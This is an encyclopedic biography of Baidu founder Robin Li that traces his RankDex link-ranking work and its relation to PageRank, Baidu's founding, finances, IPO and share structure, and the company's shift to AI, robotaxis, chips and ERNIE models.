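# Robin Li (Li Yanhong): from search engineer to head of Baidu and its AI business

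## From Peking University to Baidu's 2005 stock market listing

Robin Li (Li Yanhong, born in 1968) is a Chinese software engineer and businessman who co-founded the internet company Baidu and still runs it. Baidu became known for its search engine, the largest in China. It also now rents out computing power for artificial intelligence, trains its own language models and operates driverless taxis. Baidu's *Form 20-F* for 2025, the yearly report that foreign companies file with the US securities regulator, lists Li as chairman and chief executive. He signed Baidu's *Announcement of the 2026 First Quarter Results* (2026) in both roles in May 2026. By then search was no longer the larger part of the business. Baidu earned RMB40.0 billion in revenue in 2025 from what it classes as AI-powered business, 39% of its main division's revenue, and it reported that the share had passed half in the first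 quarter of 2026.

His career in outline:

- 1991: moves from Peking University to Buffalo, New York, to begin a doctorate
- 1994: leaves Buffalo with a master's degree and joins IDD Information Services
- 1997: joins the search company Infoseek
- January 2000: founds Baidu with Eric Xu
- September 2001: opens Baidu.com to the public
- January 2004: becomes chief executive
- August 2005: takes Baidu public on the Nasdaq exchange in New York
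- 2013 to 2018: sits on the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body

Two sources cover the years up to 2005 in some detail: Baidu's prospectus for the share sale, *Amendment No. 6 to Form F-1 Registration Statement* (2005), and Li's own account, mostly from a talk he gave at Stanford University in 2009. US law makes a company liable for false statements in a prospectus, but Li's talk had no comparable check. The two agree closely on dates and sums, but much of the anecdotal detail and nearly all the explanation of motives come only from Li.

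### Education and first jobs

Li studied information science at Peking University, according to Baidu's filings. The South China Morning Post calls the subject library science, and today it is usually called information management. Students learn to catalogue and retrieve documents, which is similar to what a search engine does. Li then entered the computer science programme at the State University of New York at Buffalo. He left in 1994 without finishing his doctorate, and the filings list only a master's degree from Buffalo.

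From May 1994 to June 1997 he was a senior consultant at IDD Information Services, a division of the publisher Dow Jones, where he worked on software for the online edition of *The Wall Street Journal*. He also devised and patented RankDex there, an early method of ranking web pages by the links pointing to them. Baidu told investors in 2005 that it had not used that patent and did not intend to.

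Li's patent work seems to have got him his next job, at Infoseek. He told an interviewer that the company had liked his research before it hired him, according to Search Engine Land's *Live Blogging Baidu CEO Robin Li At Web 2.0 Summit*. The South China Morning Post also reports a chance encounter with William Chang, then Infoseek's chief technology officer. Li was a staff engineer there from July 1997 to December 1999 and built the picture search for Go.com, Disney's web portal.

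Search engines of the mid-1990s worked mainly by counting words. A program called a crawler fetched pages, and from them the engine built an index listing, for every word, the pages that contained it. When a user typed a query, the engine pulled up the lists for those words and scored each page, commonly with some variant of this formula:

score = sum, over the words in the query, of (times the word appears on the page) × log(all pages ÷ pages containing the word)

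The logarithm gives common words less weight. In an index of a million pages, a word found on every page has a weight of log 1, which is zero. If "violin" occurs on 100 pages, its weight is 4 (in base-10 logarithms), and a page that uses it five times scores 20. A page that uses it fifty times scores 200, regardless of its quality, and violin sellers could work out that repeating the word raised a page's score. Users seldom read far down a list, so the order of results determined which sites got visitors. It also determined whether users came back to the search engine, whose owner made money by showing them advertisements.

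In 1998 the companies that owned search engines had begun to doubt that good ranking was worth money. A New York Times profile carried by the Taipei Times (2006) describes Li at a Silicon Valley picnic that summer as a "frustrated staff engineer" whose enthusiasm for search did not suit Infoseek's part-owner, Disney. At the picnic, Xu, a biochemist, introduced him to John Wu, the head of Yahoo's search team. Yahoo was losing interest in search too, and later handed its searches over to Google. The profile is the best available evidence of why Li left Infoseek. In his Stanford talk, *Lessons From China*, Li (2009) starts the story after Baidu's founding and gives no reason for leaving. He told the Web 2.0 interviewer that he lost all his stock options by moving to Beijing.

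### Founding Baidu

Xu had been studying start-ups for a while, and in 1998 he made a documentary about Silicon Valley. *Baidu Reveries* (2018), a blog post by an early investor, reports that Xu later described the film to the investor as "the prelude to making of Baidu". He and Li founded the company in January 2000. In February two American firms, Integrity Partners and Peninsula Capital, each bought 2.4 million shares at 25 cents a share, for a total of US$1.2 million, the same figure Li gave at Stanford.

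Li's own account is the only source for how he used the money. He says he promised the investors that it would last six months, then told his staff to make it last twelve. The engineers worked out of a three-star hotel and complained that they got two pay rises a year while friends at other internet companies got three. When the dot-com bubble burst, Baidu had about twenty employees and more than half its cash left, and Li went looking for another US$10 million. Many venture capitalists turned him down as too expensive. The prospectus confirms that Baidu sold 9.6 million shares at US$1.0415 in September 2000, raising almost exactly US$10 million. Three quarters of that came from the venture firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson ePlanet. The investor in *Baidu Reveries* remembers putting in US$8 million while the founders "were still brainstorming business models", but the share count works out at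 US$7.5 million.

Baidu did have a business model, but it was a poor one. It supplied search to Chinese web portals, which showed the results under their own names. By Li's account, it signed up Sina, Sohu, Netease and Yahoo China, which together had more than 80% of Chinese search traffic, but it kept losing money. He told the Stanford students that the portals wanted the cheapest search technology, not the best. The same indifference had frustrated him at Infoseek.

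In the summer of 2001 Li decided that Baidu should run its own search site, which meant competing with all its paying customers. He recalls a lot of argument among the managers, the board and the investors before he got his way. Baidu.com opened on 20 September 2001. He soon found that its results were not good enough, and for about ten months he worked as the engineers' project manager, with meetings twice a day. He says he set aside the job of chief executive to do this, but the prospectus lists him as president until December 2003 and as chief executive only from January 2004.

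Li presents 2001 as a clean break, but the accounts show a slower change. These are the figures Baidu reported, in millions of RMB:

| | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online marketing | 4.3 | 31.8 | 106.9 |
| Search supplied to portals | 5.0 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Search software for companies | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| Net revenue, after business tax | 10.5 | 38.6 | 110.9 |
| Net profit or loss | −18.6 | −8.9 | 12.0 |

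In 2002, the first full year of its public site, Baidu still earned more revenue from the portals than from advertisers. Online marketing pulled far ahead of its other sources of revenue in 2003, and Baidu made its first quarterly profit at the start of 2004. For all of 2004, it made a profit equivalent to US$1.45 million on net revenue of US$13.4 million.

### How a bid became a position

Most of the marketing revenue came from paid placement, in which advertisers bid for positions in search results and paid for each click. An advertiser opened a prepaid account, wrote a short description of its site, chose keywords and set a price per click for each. Baidu's system checked that the keyword was relevant to the link, then ranked the paid links by price alone, highest first.

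If three florists bid 3, 2 and 1 per click for the same keyword, they appear in that order, and each can see the others' bids. The top florist can pay a fixed 3 per click or let the system lower the charge to the minimum that keeps first place, slightly over 2. If a fourth florist bids 4, the other three move down, regardless of the quality of the newcomer's flowers.

Collecting payment was harder than ranking the bids because few small Chinese firms could pay online. Baidu therefore relied on more than 200 regional distributors, who took payment in advance and bought credit at a discount. In the prospectus's example, a distributor pays RMB100 for 150 units of credit and passes some on to a customer. If the customer bids one unit per click and gets 50 clicks, Baidu records RMB33.33 in revenue. The number of marketing customers grew from about 9,960 in 2002 to over 34,600 in 2004, and average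 spending per customer rose from RMB431 to RMB3,083, partly because more bidders pushed up the price of each keyword.

Baidu believed it was the first company in China to auction positions this way, but Overture, an American company that Yahoo had bought, held a US patent on the method and had applied for a Chinese one before Baidu did. Baidu's lawyers expected the Chinese authorities to refuse both applications because they covered business methods. Chinese law did not yet class paid placement as advertising, and Baidu ran the service through a subsidiary with no advertising licence. Some of its customers were already in health care, eleven years before the scandal over medical advertising on Baidu.

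### Music and censorship

Critics at the time had a less flattering explanation for Baidu's growth, namely pirated music and a readiness to censor.

The music charge concerned Baidu MP3 Search, which let users look up songs by artist or title and linked them to files on other people's sites. It also offered charts of the most popular songs. The service covered nearly four million songs and other media files. Baidu told investors that it accounted for a fifth of the company's traffic in July 2005, citing figures from the traffic-measuring firm Alexa. Two copyright suits were pending in China, one over music and one over films.

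Baidu replied that it stored no music or films, that an algorithm generated the music links, and that it removed a link once it knew of an infringement or the copyright holder gave notice. This reply closely followed Chinese case law. In 2001 a Beijing court had cleared a company that linked to a pirated book without knowing it. In an earlier case a court had found against a company that kept such links up after a complaint, and ordered it to pay RMB3,000, about US$360. With damages that low, the legal risk in China was small. The traffic figure strongly suggests that piracy helped Baidu grow, and Baidu warned that losing the music service could materially harm it. It is harder to tell how much revenue depended on music, because the accounts do not list it separately and advertisers paid for clicks on their own links.

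In June 2002 the authorities made Baidu shut down its server for a week and pay a fine of RMB10,000 because its search results contained material that the police considered socially harmful. By 2005 Baidu monitored its own sites, and its policy was to remove links to pages that it knew broke Chinese law. Obeying the censorship rules kept Baidu open, but its Chinese competitors had to obey them too. Baidu benefited more clearly from China's limits on foreign ownership of internet companies, and it told investors that it might face stronger American competition if China relaxed these limits.

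Li leaves all this out of his own explanation. When a Stanford student asked how China's internet policies had affected Baidu, he talked about new industries developing faster than the law and the need for good communication with officials. He said the American search companies failed because they misjudged the market. They enlarged their indexes by 50% a year, he said, while the amount of Chinese text online tripled, and Baidu tripled its index to match. This is probably partly true, but it comes from the competitor who won, and the filings cannot confirm what his rivals were thinking.

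### The listing

In June 2004, Google paid US$5.0 million for 749,625 Baidu shares as part of a US$15 million funding round. It held 2.6% of the company just before the 2005 listing. In its prospectus for the listing, Baidu named Google as one of its main competitors.

To win over American investors, Baidu presented itself as the company that understood Chinese better. The claim had substance. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a search engine has to divide a sentence into words before it can index them. But Li admitted at Stanford that the campaign was "mostly for the IPO". Before then, he had avoided stressing that Baidu was Chinese because he feared people would think it was cheap.

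Strong demand led the underwriters to raise the price range from US$19–21 to US$23–25 a share, and then to set the price at US$27. Baidu (2005) announced the sale of 4,040,402 shares, worth about US$109 million, on 5 August 2005. The company sold 3,208,696 of these, raising roughly US$87 million before fees, and existing shareholders sold the rest. At the offer price, Renaissance Capital, an investment firm that follows new listings, valued the whole company at US$898 million, or 42 times its revenue over the previous year, while Google was trading at 19 times.

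The shares opened at US$66. They reached US$151.21 during the day (China Daily, *China's google Baidu soars in Nasdaq debut*, 2005) and closed at US$122.54, 354% above the US$27 offer price (Shread, *Baidu.com Gets Rousing Welcome*, 2005). It was the market's largest first-day gain in five years. At the closing price, Baidu was worth about US$4.1 billion, though its profit the year before was less than US$1.5 million. Li remembered the day as "a very miserable thing for me", because he had prepared to deliver results that would justify a share price of US$27, or perhaps US$40.

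### Votes and control

Baidu went public with dual-class shares. New investors bought Class A shares, with one vote each, while existing shareholders held Class B shares, with ten. This structure did not give Li control of the company at the time of the listing. After the offering there were 4,344,877 Class A and 27,973,716 Class B shares, which together carried about 284 million votes. Li, counting options and family holdings, had 7.27 million shares, nearly all of them Class B. That was 22.4% of the company and about 25% of the votes. His share of the votes was only slightly larger than his share of the company because the other large owners also had ten votes a share. One of them, Draper Fisher Jurvetson ePlanet, had 8.19 million shares and could outvote him.

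Li also had influence over Baidu through his stake in Baidu Netcom, the Chinese firm that held the licences for Baidu's websites because of limits on foreign ownership. He and Xu owned Netcom personally, with Li as the main shareholder. The listed company, registered in the Cayman Islands, controlled Netcom only by contract. Li had signed over his Netcom votes by an irrevocable power of attorney, but Baidu still warned investors about his conflict of interest and could not promise that the contracts would hold.

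Li's voting power could grow without his buying any shares. A Class B share becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an outsider, and loses nine of its ten votes. When early investors sell, the remaining Class B holders therefore have a larger share of the total vote. Baidu split each share into 80 in 2021, and at the end of 2025 it had 2,198 million Class A and 524 million Class B shares. The Class B shares made up 19% of the equity and carried 70% of the votes. An owner of 372 million Class B shares, less than 14% of the company, would have a majority of the votes.

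Adjusted for the split, Li held about 575 million Class B shares just after the 2005 offering, more than the total that now exists. He must have sold or converted some since, but the numbers are consistent with the venture investors having left and Li holding most of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Under the 2005 articles, all Class B shares would become ordinary one-vote shares if Li and his affiliates ever held less than 5% of them.

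## RankDex and its relation to Google's PageRank

RankDex, the experimental search engine that Li built at IDD Information Services, ranked a page by the number of links to it and by their anchor text, the clickable words of a link, which usually describe the page it leads to. It did not use the text of the page itself. IDD called the ranking method Hyperlink Vector Voting (HVV).

The patents and papers support the claim that RankDex came before PageRank, the method Larry Page devised and Google used, but only if the claim is worded carefully. There is little evidence that Baidu grew out of RankDex. Popular accounts of Li's career often make both claims.

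### How Hyperlink Vector Voting works

Li wanted a ranking that website owners could not manipulate by repeating words. The patent on his method, *Hypertext Document Retrieval System and Method* (1999), gives the example of a page with "Java tutorial" on each of its hundred lines, which would outrank the real tutorial from Sun, the maker of the Java programming language. Owners have less control over the words in links to their pages, because other people choose most of them. In *Toward a Qualitative Search Engine*, Li (1998) compared these links to citations of an academic paper, which are a rough guide to its quality and subject.

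The method has five steps:

1. A crawler fetches pages and records every link it finds, with its target and its anchor text.
2. The engine indexes each target page under the words of the anchor text pointing to it. The page's own words play no part.
3. It weights each word by rarity. The 1998 paper uses the same formula as the word-counting engines, but applies it to the anchor text of incoming links instead of the page's own text.
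4. When a user types a query, the engine compares it with each link. It multiplies the query's weight for each word by the link's weight for the same word, and adds up the results. Mathematicians call this sum a dot product.
5. It adds together the results for all the links to a page, and this total is the page's score.

Li's example has four pages and three links. Page A links to page B with the words "good tutorial on Java". Page C links to B with "Java tutorial" and to D with "Sun's Java site". The word "Java" appears in links to two of the four pages, so its weight is log(4 ÷ 2), which is 1 in base-2 logarithms. Every other word appears in links to only one page and has a weight of 2. The query "Java tutorial" therefore becomes the vector (1, 2).

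| Anchor text | Target | Weights, in word order | Dot product with the query | The same, scaled to unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good tutorial on Java | B | 2, 2, 2, 1 | 5 | 0.620 |
| Java tutorial | B | 1, 2 | 5 | 1.000 |
| Sun's Java site | D | 2, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.149 |

The formula printed in the 1998 paper gives B a score of 10 and D a score of 1, but the paper reports 1.62 and 0.149. Getting those figures requires scaling each list of weights to unit length, which means dividing the dot product by the lengths of both lists. The query has length √(1² + 2²) = √5 and the first link has length √(2² + 2² + 2² + 1²) = √13, so that link scores 5 ÷ √65, or 0.620. The patent prints the scaled formula with a simpler weight, one divided by the number of pages. In this example, the change halves every weight, so the scaled scores stay the same.

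Without the scaling, both links to B would count for 5, although one matches the query exactly and the other contains two extra words. Scaling makes an exact match count as one full vote and a looser match as part of one, so no link counts for more than one vote, however many words it contains.

Pages A and C score zero because nobody links to them, even though both contain the words "Java" and "tutorial". Li proposed breaking such ties with an ordinary word-counting score. In his example, A gets 0.6 and C gets 0.8, so the final order is B, D, C, A.

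Because HVV relies on other people's descriptions of a page, it can find the page under words that the page never uses. A page called "California Immigration Attorneys" can turn up in a search for "lawyer" if somebody has used that word in a link to it. HVV can find photographs and pages in foreign languages the same way. IDD Information Services' *Hyperlink Search Engine*, the 1997 web page for RankDex, points out that even misspellings help. People looking for the car-price guide Kelley Blue Book could type "Kelly bluebook" and find it, because people who linked to the guide had made the same mistakes.

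### The 1997 test

*Beyond Relevance Ranking* (Li and Rafsky, 1997), the first paper on the method, offered only a couple of sample searches as evidence. It reported that RankDex put Netscape's home page first for the query "netscape", which most search engines failed to do. For "Sandra Bullock", RankDex put an award-winning fan page first.

The 1998 paper reports a comparison Li ran in 1997 between RankDex and four commercial search engines. His crawler had collected about 5.3 million pages. The index took up 100 megabytes, about a fifth of the usual size, because it held only links. No list of correct answers existed for web searches, so Li compared the results with the choices of human editors at LookSmart, a web directory. He sent ten short queries to each engine and counted how many of its top ten results were among the editors' choices, which totaled 79 sites.

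| Search engine | Matches with LookSmart's 79 sites |
|---|---|
| RankDex | 18 |
| Excite | 5 |
| Infoseek | 4 |
| AltaVista | 2 |
| Lycos | 0 |

RankDex had more matches than Excite on nine of the ten queries and the same number on the tenth. Ten queries is a tiny sample, but if the two engines had been equally good, RankDex would have won all nine of the others by chance only about once in 500 tries.

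The choice of queries and yardstick is a bigger problem. Li searched for popular subjects such as "Microsoft", "Las Vegas" and "airlines", which had a great many links. LookSmart's editors probably tended to choose well-known sites, which attract links. RankDex may therefore have scored well for finding popular sites, whether or not they were the most useful. Li argued that most people do search for popular things, with an average of 1.5 words per query, but he acknowledged that the yardstick was imperfect. For "real estate", LookSmart's choices included the home page of Arthur Andersen, a consulting firm, and left out some good pages that the search engines had found.

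RankDex also had a much smaller index than its competitors, which covered 20 to 50 million pages each. To test whether HVV would help a larger engine, Li took Excite's first 500 results for each query, collected the links on those pages and used them to reorder the results. The new top tens contained 15 of LookSmart's choices. This is better evidence for the method than the first test, because the two rankings covered the same 500 pages for each query, but it still depends on the same ten queries and the same editors.

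The paper has some small errors. AltaVista has two matches in the table but one in the text. Excite has five matches in the first test and six in the second, because a match for "Yahoo" appears only in the second table. Li calls the rise to 15 matches a 300% increase, but it is 200% from five and 150% from six. None of them changes the order of the search engines.

One of two weaknesses Li saw in HVV itself was link spam. In his experiments, RankDex counted repeated links from the same site as separate votes, so a site owner could raise a page's ranking by linking to it repeatedly. Li proposed counting each link only once per site, and thought that getting many sites to cooperate in spamming would be much harder. His reasoning holds for independent sites but overlooks spammers who set up many sites of their own.

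HVV's other weakness was rare topics. If only a few pages cover a subject, there are few votes, and the result might be random. Li therefore wanted HVV to work alongside conventional ranking, which would take over when the link scores were too low to trust. Because HVV relied on links, a new page, however good, would get no score from it until somebody linked to the page.

### How PageRank differs

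HVV gives a link on an obscure page the same vote as an identical link on a famous one. Page set out to correct this kind of equality. Page (2001), in *Method for Node Ranking in a Linked Database*, defined the rank of a page by the ranks of the pages that link to it:

rank of a page = α ÷ N + (1 − α) × sum, over the pages linking to it, of (that page's rank ÷ the number of links on it)

N is the number of pages on the web. Page explained the formula by imagining someone who surfs the web at random. At each step, the surfer usually follows a link from the current page, but with probability α jumps to a random page. A page's rank is the probability that the surfer is there after many steps, so all the ranks add up to 1.

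Page's example has three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. He suggested an α of 0.1 to 0.15 for practical use but set it to 0.5 here to keep the sums simple, which gives three equations:

- A = 1/6 + C/2
- B = 1/6 + A/4
- C = 1/6 + A/4 + B/2

The solution is A = 14/39, B = 10/39 and C = 15/39. A and B have one incoming link each, but A ranks well above B. A's link comes from C, which has the highest rank and links only to A. B's link comes from A, which ranks nearly as high as C, but its vote is split between B and C. Most of the gap between A and B therefore comes from this split, and only a little from C's higher rank.

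The definition looks circular, since the ranks of A and C depend on each other. Page solved this by starting with equal ranks and applying the formula repeatedly. In the example, the ranks of A, B and C start at 0.333 each. After one round they are 0.333, 0.250 and 0.417, and after three rounds they are 0.354, 0.260 and 0.385, already close to the exact values of 0.359, 0.256 and 0.385. He expected about 100 rounds to be enough for millions of pages.

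HVV has no such recursion, because the weight of a page's vote does not depend on which pages link to that page. If all four links in Page's example read "Java tutorial" and a user searches for those words, the formula in Li's patent gives A and B one vote each and C two.

This affects how easily spammers can raise a page's rank. Suppose α is 0.15 and a spammer sets up a page that nobody links to. Its rank is 0.15 ÷ N, and a single link from it passes on 85% of that, roughly an eighth of the average page's rank. In HVV the same link can count as a full vote. Recursion makes spamming harder but doesn't stop it, because a spammer can still create thousands of worthless pages. Page suggested further defences, such as ignoring links within a single web domain, which resembles Li's plan to count repeated links only once.

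PageRank, however, doesn't measure what a page is about, so a page has the same rank whether the user is looking for Java or guinea pigs. A search engine therefore needs a separate way to find pages that match the query, and Page's patent proposes using their text, their titles and the anchor text of links to them. The engine then combines the quality of the match with the rank. HVV measures both subject and popularity in a single score, but it measures popularity more crudely.

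### Who was first

The main patent dates are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June 1996 | Priority date listed for the international application on Li's method |
| 10 January 1997 | Page's provisional US application |
| 5 February 1997 | Li's US application |
| 17 June 1997 | International application on Li's method |
| 9 January 1998 | Page's full US application |
| 6 July 1999 | Grant of Li's US patent |
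| 4 September 2001 | Grant of Page's US patent |

A patent application's priority date is the date used to decide whether it came first, and is often the date of an earlier filing. By the dates printed on the two US patents, Page was 26 days ahead of Li, because his patent claims the date of his provisional application and Li's lists no earlier filing. The argument that Li was first depends on the 1996 date, which the Google Patents entry for *Hypertext document retrieval system and method* lists under the international and Australian applications. That date would put him almost seven months ahead.

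The 1996 date is probably right, because the international application followed exactly a year later, and international rules give applicants twelve months to claim the date of an earlier filing. But the date alone does not show how much of HVV the 1996 filing contained or who had the idea first. US law at the time gave priority to the first person to invent, not the first to file.

Li and Page also claimed different inventions. Li's patent claims a method of indexing pages under the words in the links that point to them, and of ranking pages by comparing those words with the query and adding up the results. Page's method scores each page by the scores of the pages that link to it. Li may well have built the first search engine to rank pages by the anchor text of incoming links, but that does not make him the inventor of PageRank.

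Others had connected anchor text with the page it points to before Li did. Page's patent credits this to the World Wide Web Worm, an early search tool that Oliver McBryan presented at a conference in Geneva in May 1994. Another patent application, *Hypertext document retrieving apparatus for retrieving hypertext documents relating to each other* (1997), describes storing a page together with the anchor text of the pages that link to it. Its Japanese priority date is 22 May 1996, nearly four weeks before Li's earliest date. Counting links was not new either, as Li's own comparison with academic citations shows. Li's contribution was to combine the two in a ranking and show that it worked on millions of pages.

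Page's patent describes RankDex under its other name, the Hyperlink Search Engine, and gives its web address. It says that RankDex ranks a page by how well the query matches the anchor text of incoming links, but does not mention that RankDex adds up the votes from those links. This omission makes RankDex sound less like a measure of popularity than it was. The patent discusses citation counting separately, as a well-known idea. The description proves that Page knew of RankDex before his patent was granted, but not that he took the idea of recursive ranking from it, since RankDex did not rank pages recursively.

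The firm evidence for a public RankDex site starts in 1997, although many accounts say that it opened in 1996. IDD's web page has a 1997 copyright notice and describes the site as the first public use of HVV. In *Hyperlink Search Engine*, a message to an online discussion group on 29 July that year, Fabulich (1997) wrote that he had come across RankDex a few days earlier and that it was the best search engine he had seen. Li could have had a working version in 1996, but a patent filing from that year would not prove that the public could use it.

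### Did Baidu use RankDex?

Li invented the method but did not own the patent, because he signed it over to IDD Information Services in June 1997, the month he left the company. IDD had already said on its RankDex page that anyone else who wanted to use the method would need a licence once the patent was granted, and had suggested a share of advertising revenue as payment.

According to the patent's Google Patents entry, IDD's parent company changed its name to Tradeline.com in February 2000, a month after Li and Xu founded Baidu. The patent passed to the software company SunGard in 2002 and later to companies in the FIS financial technology group. The entry does not list Baidu as an owner.

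This does not rule out a licence, which may not appear in a list of owners. Baidu may not have needed one anyway, because a US patent does not cover what a company does in China. The best evidence is therefore the denial in Baidu's 2005 prospectus, since Baidu had little reason to play down a connection that would have impressed investors.

However, Baidu denied only that it used the patent, so its engine may still have counted links or used anchor text in some other way. Li had spent years working on both, and anyone could read about HVV in his 1998 paper. He probably used that experience at Baidu, but this is an inference from his career and falls well short of showing that Baidu ran on RankDex.

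## Baidu's turn from search to AI

Search advertising paid for Baidu's work on artificial intelligence, and Google's withdrawal from mainland China made that advertising more profitable. In January 2010, after hackers broke into its systems, Google announced that it would stop censoring its Chinese results. On 22 March it began sending mainland users to its Hong Kong site. The research firm Analysys International estimated that Google's share of Chinese search revenue fell from 35.6% at the end of 2009 to 19.6% a year later, while Baidu's rose from 58.4% to 75.5%.

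Baidu's revenue grew by 78% in 2010, to RMB7.9 billion, and its profit more than doubled, to RMB3.5 billion. Google's exit cannot explain all of this growth, because Baidu already led the market and had just moved its advertisers to Phoenix Nest, a new auction that weighed an advertisement's quality as well as the bid. Li now had a large profit and no strong competitor in search, so he could pay for research that might earn nothing for years. Baidu's research and development spending rose from RMB0.7 billion in 2010 to RMB4.1 billion in 2013 and RMB10.2 billion in 2015. These totals cover all of Baidu's engineering, so its spending on AI was lower.

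### The institute and Andrew Ng

In January 2013 Li announced an Institute of Deep Learning and made himself its director. Deep learning trains networks with many layers on large amounts of data, so that programmers do not have to write the rules. Few companies had noticed the technique by then. A network from the University of Toronto had won a major image-recognition contest only a few months earlier. Cade Metz recounts in *Genius Makers* (2021) that Baidu bid for the tiny company the network's creators had set up, but lost the auction to Google.

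In May 2014 Baidu hired Andrew Ng as chief scientist. Ng, who taught at Stanford and had helped start Google's deep learning project, ran Baidu's research from a new laboratory in California. The laboratory's best-known early work was Deep Speech, a speech recogniser that learned directly from recordings and their transcripts.

### The Wei Zexi case

Wei Zexi was a 21-year-old student at Xidian University in Xi'an with synovial sarcoma, a rare soft-tissue cancer. His family searched Baidu for treatments and found the Second Hospital of the Beijing Armed Police Corps near the top of the results. The hospital offered an immune therapy in which doctors take cells from the patient's blood, multiply them in a laboratory and put them back. Wei wrote on the question-and-answer site Zhihu that a doctor had told the family the method came from Stanford and could give him another twenty years. They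 spent more than RMB200,000 on it, but the cancer spread. Wei died on 12 April 2016.

Wei's post spread widely after his death. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and the health and commerce authorities jointly investigated Baidu and reported on 9 May. They found that Baidu's paid placement had influenced Wei's choice of hospital, and that Baidu gave too much weight to price in its ranking and did not mark paid results clearly enough. A parallel inquiry found that the hospital had illegally contracted out its treatment centre to a private company.

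The regulators ordered Baidu to:

- remove medical advertisers without proper licences
- rank paid results mainly by the advertiser's credibility instead of its bid
- label advertisements clearly and limit them to 30% of a results page
- handle complaints faster and compensate users whom fraudulent advertisers had harmed

Baidu said it had dropped 2,518 medical institutions and promised RMB1 billion for compensation. Li warned his staff that if Baidu lost its users' support, it would be thirty days from bankruptcy.

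In June 2016 Baidu cut its second-quarter revenue forecast by about RMB2 billion, or a tenth. Third-quarter revenue was 0.7% lower than a year earlier, partly because Baidu no longer counted the travel site Qunar's sales as its own. The number of active advertisers fell by 16%. Revenue for the full year still grew by 6%, compared with 35% in 2015.

Baidu's turn to AI began before the case, as the institute, Ng's laboratory and a self-driving unit all existed by the end of 2015. Research spending did not jump afterwards and was RMB10.2 billion again in 2016. But Baidu did reorganise eight months after the regulators' report. The case had shown how much of its growth depended on advertisers it could no longer accept, and judging by the timing, this probably made Li readier to reorganise the company around something else. Users' move from the web to mobile apps was also pushing him in that direction.

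### "AI first" and two departures

In January 2017 Li appointed Qi Lu, a former Microsoft executive, as president and chief operating officer. Under his "AI first" programme, Lu closed or sold the businesses that had no place in an AI company. Baidu shut its medical business unit and sold its food delivery service that year.

Ng announced his resignation in March 2017, two months after Lu's arrival, when the AI group had about 1,300 people. His public farewell praised the team and mentioned no quarrel. He wrote that he wanted to work on AI's effects on society more broadly. Lu gave up his post in 2018, after about eighteen months. Baidu said that personal and family reasons kept him from working full-time in China, and its shares fell by more than 9% on the news. Li had now lost both of the outsiders he had hired to lead the turn to AI, though the stated reasons for their departures may be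 the whole truth.

### Self-driving cars

Baidu began self-driving research in 2013 and in April 2017 announced Apollo, a software platform that it offered free to carmakers. That July, Li rode to a Baidu conference in a self-driving car on a Beijing ring road, and the traffic police opened an inquiry into the ride. Baidu later built its own taxi service, Apollo Go, and in August 2022 received the first Chinese permits to charge for rides in cars with nobody at the wheel, in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing.

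The service gave 3.1 million rides in the third quarter of 2025, more than three times as many as a year earlier, and had given over 17 million in all by that November (TechNode, *Baidu Q3 adjusted net profit declines while AI revenue grows*, 2025). A year later it had reached 30 cities, and its cars had driven more than 390 million kilometres autonomously, about 34 million of them in the third quarter of 2026 (杨, *百度Q3财报*, 2026). Distance is a weaker measure of demand than rides, since cars can also drive empty or on tests. Baidu doubled its fleet in Dubai during that quarter, and it also runs driverless taxis commercially in Abu Dhabi. In London it had only begun road tests in July, with Uber and Lyft as partners (TechNode, *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time*, 2026).

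Many of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic on the evening of 31 March 2026 in Wuhan, long the service's showpiece. The cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, and their safety rule was to stop where they were, even on ring roads. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese technology commentary, puts the number of stopped cars at between 80 and 100, while the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu records at least 100. Some drivers ran into the back of stationary taxis, but the police reported no injuries. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours because the emergency button did not bring help.

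A rule that made sense for one faulty car was dangerous when it applied to a hundred at once. Baidu suspended the Wuhan service on 1 April. A draft national standard completed in June requires self-driving systems to use the on-board computer to handle a lost connection. The Chinese authorities allowed robotaxis again in July after a halt of several months, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). Apollo Go was back in three Wuhan districts in early August, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

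It is unclear whether the taxis make money. 数智研究社 reports that after the failure, Baidu's managers stopped pursuing mileage and permits and aimed for a positive gross margin instead. This suggests the service as a whole did not yet have one.

### Chips and cloud

In 2018 Baidu announced its first Kunlun chip, an accelerator that performs many of a neural network's multiplications at once. Baidu uses Kunlun chips itself and rents them out through its cloud, along with other makers' chips. The decision to develop its own chips looks better now than it did then, because American export controls have kept Nvidia's best chips out of China since 2022.

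*李彦宏首提“组织进化三原则”，判断AI下一幕是智能组织* (2026), on the state news agency's site 新华网, reports that Baidu's newest chip, the M100, has gone on the market on schedule and that the more powerful M300 will follow in 2027. The article reads like Baidu publicity. Five days later, 东方财富网's *百度第三季度GPU云收入增长191%，昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026) reported that the M100 should be ready for mass production by the end of the year. The reports could both be true if Baidu has sold only a small number of M100s so far.

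Baidu's AI revenue is growing in its cloud business. AI cloud infrastructure brought in RMB8.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 94% more than a year before, and revenue from renting out AI chips nearly tripled. 财新网's *财报公告* (2026), published in the promotional section of a business news site, adds that the three largest chip-rental customers all renewed for several years, one of them for a term six times as long as its previous one. Li told analysts that new computing capacity was paying for itself sooner. Longer contracts would support his claim, but outsiders cannot check it because Baidu does not publish the cloud business's profit.

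### ERNIE

Baidu was also early in language models. In 2019, Yu Sun and colleagues at Baidu introduced ERNIE as a Chinese answer to Google's BERT, a model that learned by filling in blanks. BERT's Chinese version hid single characters. If the second character of a two-character city name was hidden, the model could usually guess it from the first, and learned little about the city. ERNIE hid the whole name, so the model had to work it out from the rest of the sentence. In December 2019, a later version of ERNIE ranked first on GLUE, a set of English tests, ahead of Google and Microsoft.

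Researchers at Baidu's Californian laboratory had also shown, in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness et al., 2017), that the errors of neural networks fall along a regular curve as the training data grows. This finding later became central to the whole industry. OpenAI published its better-known scaling laws more than two years later and relied on them when it built GPT-3.

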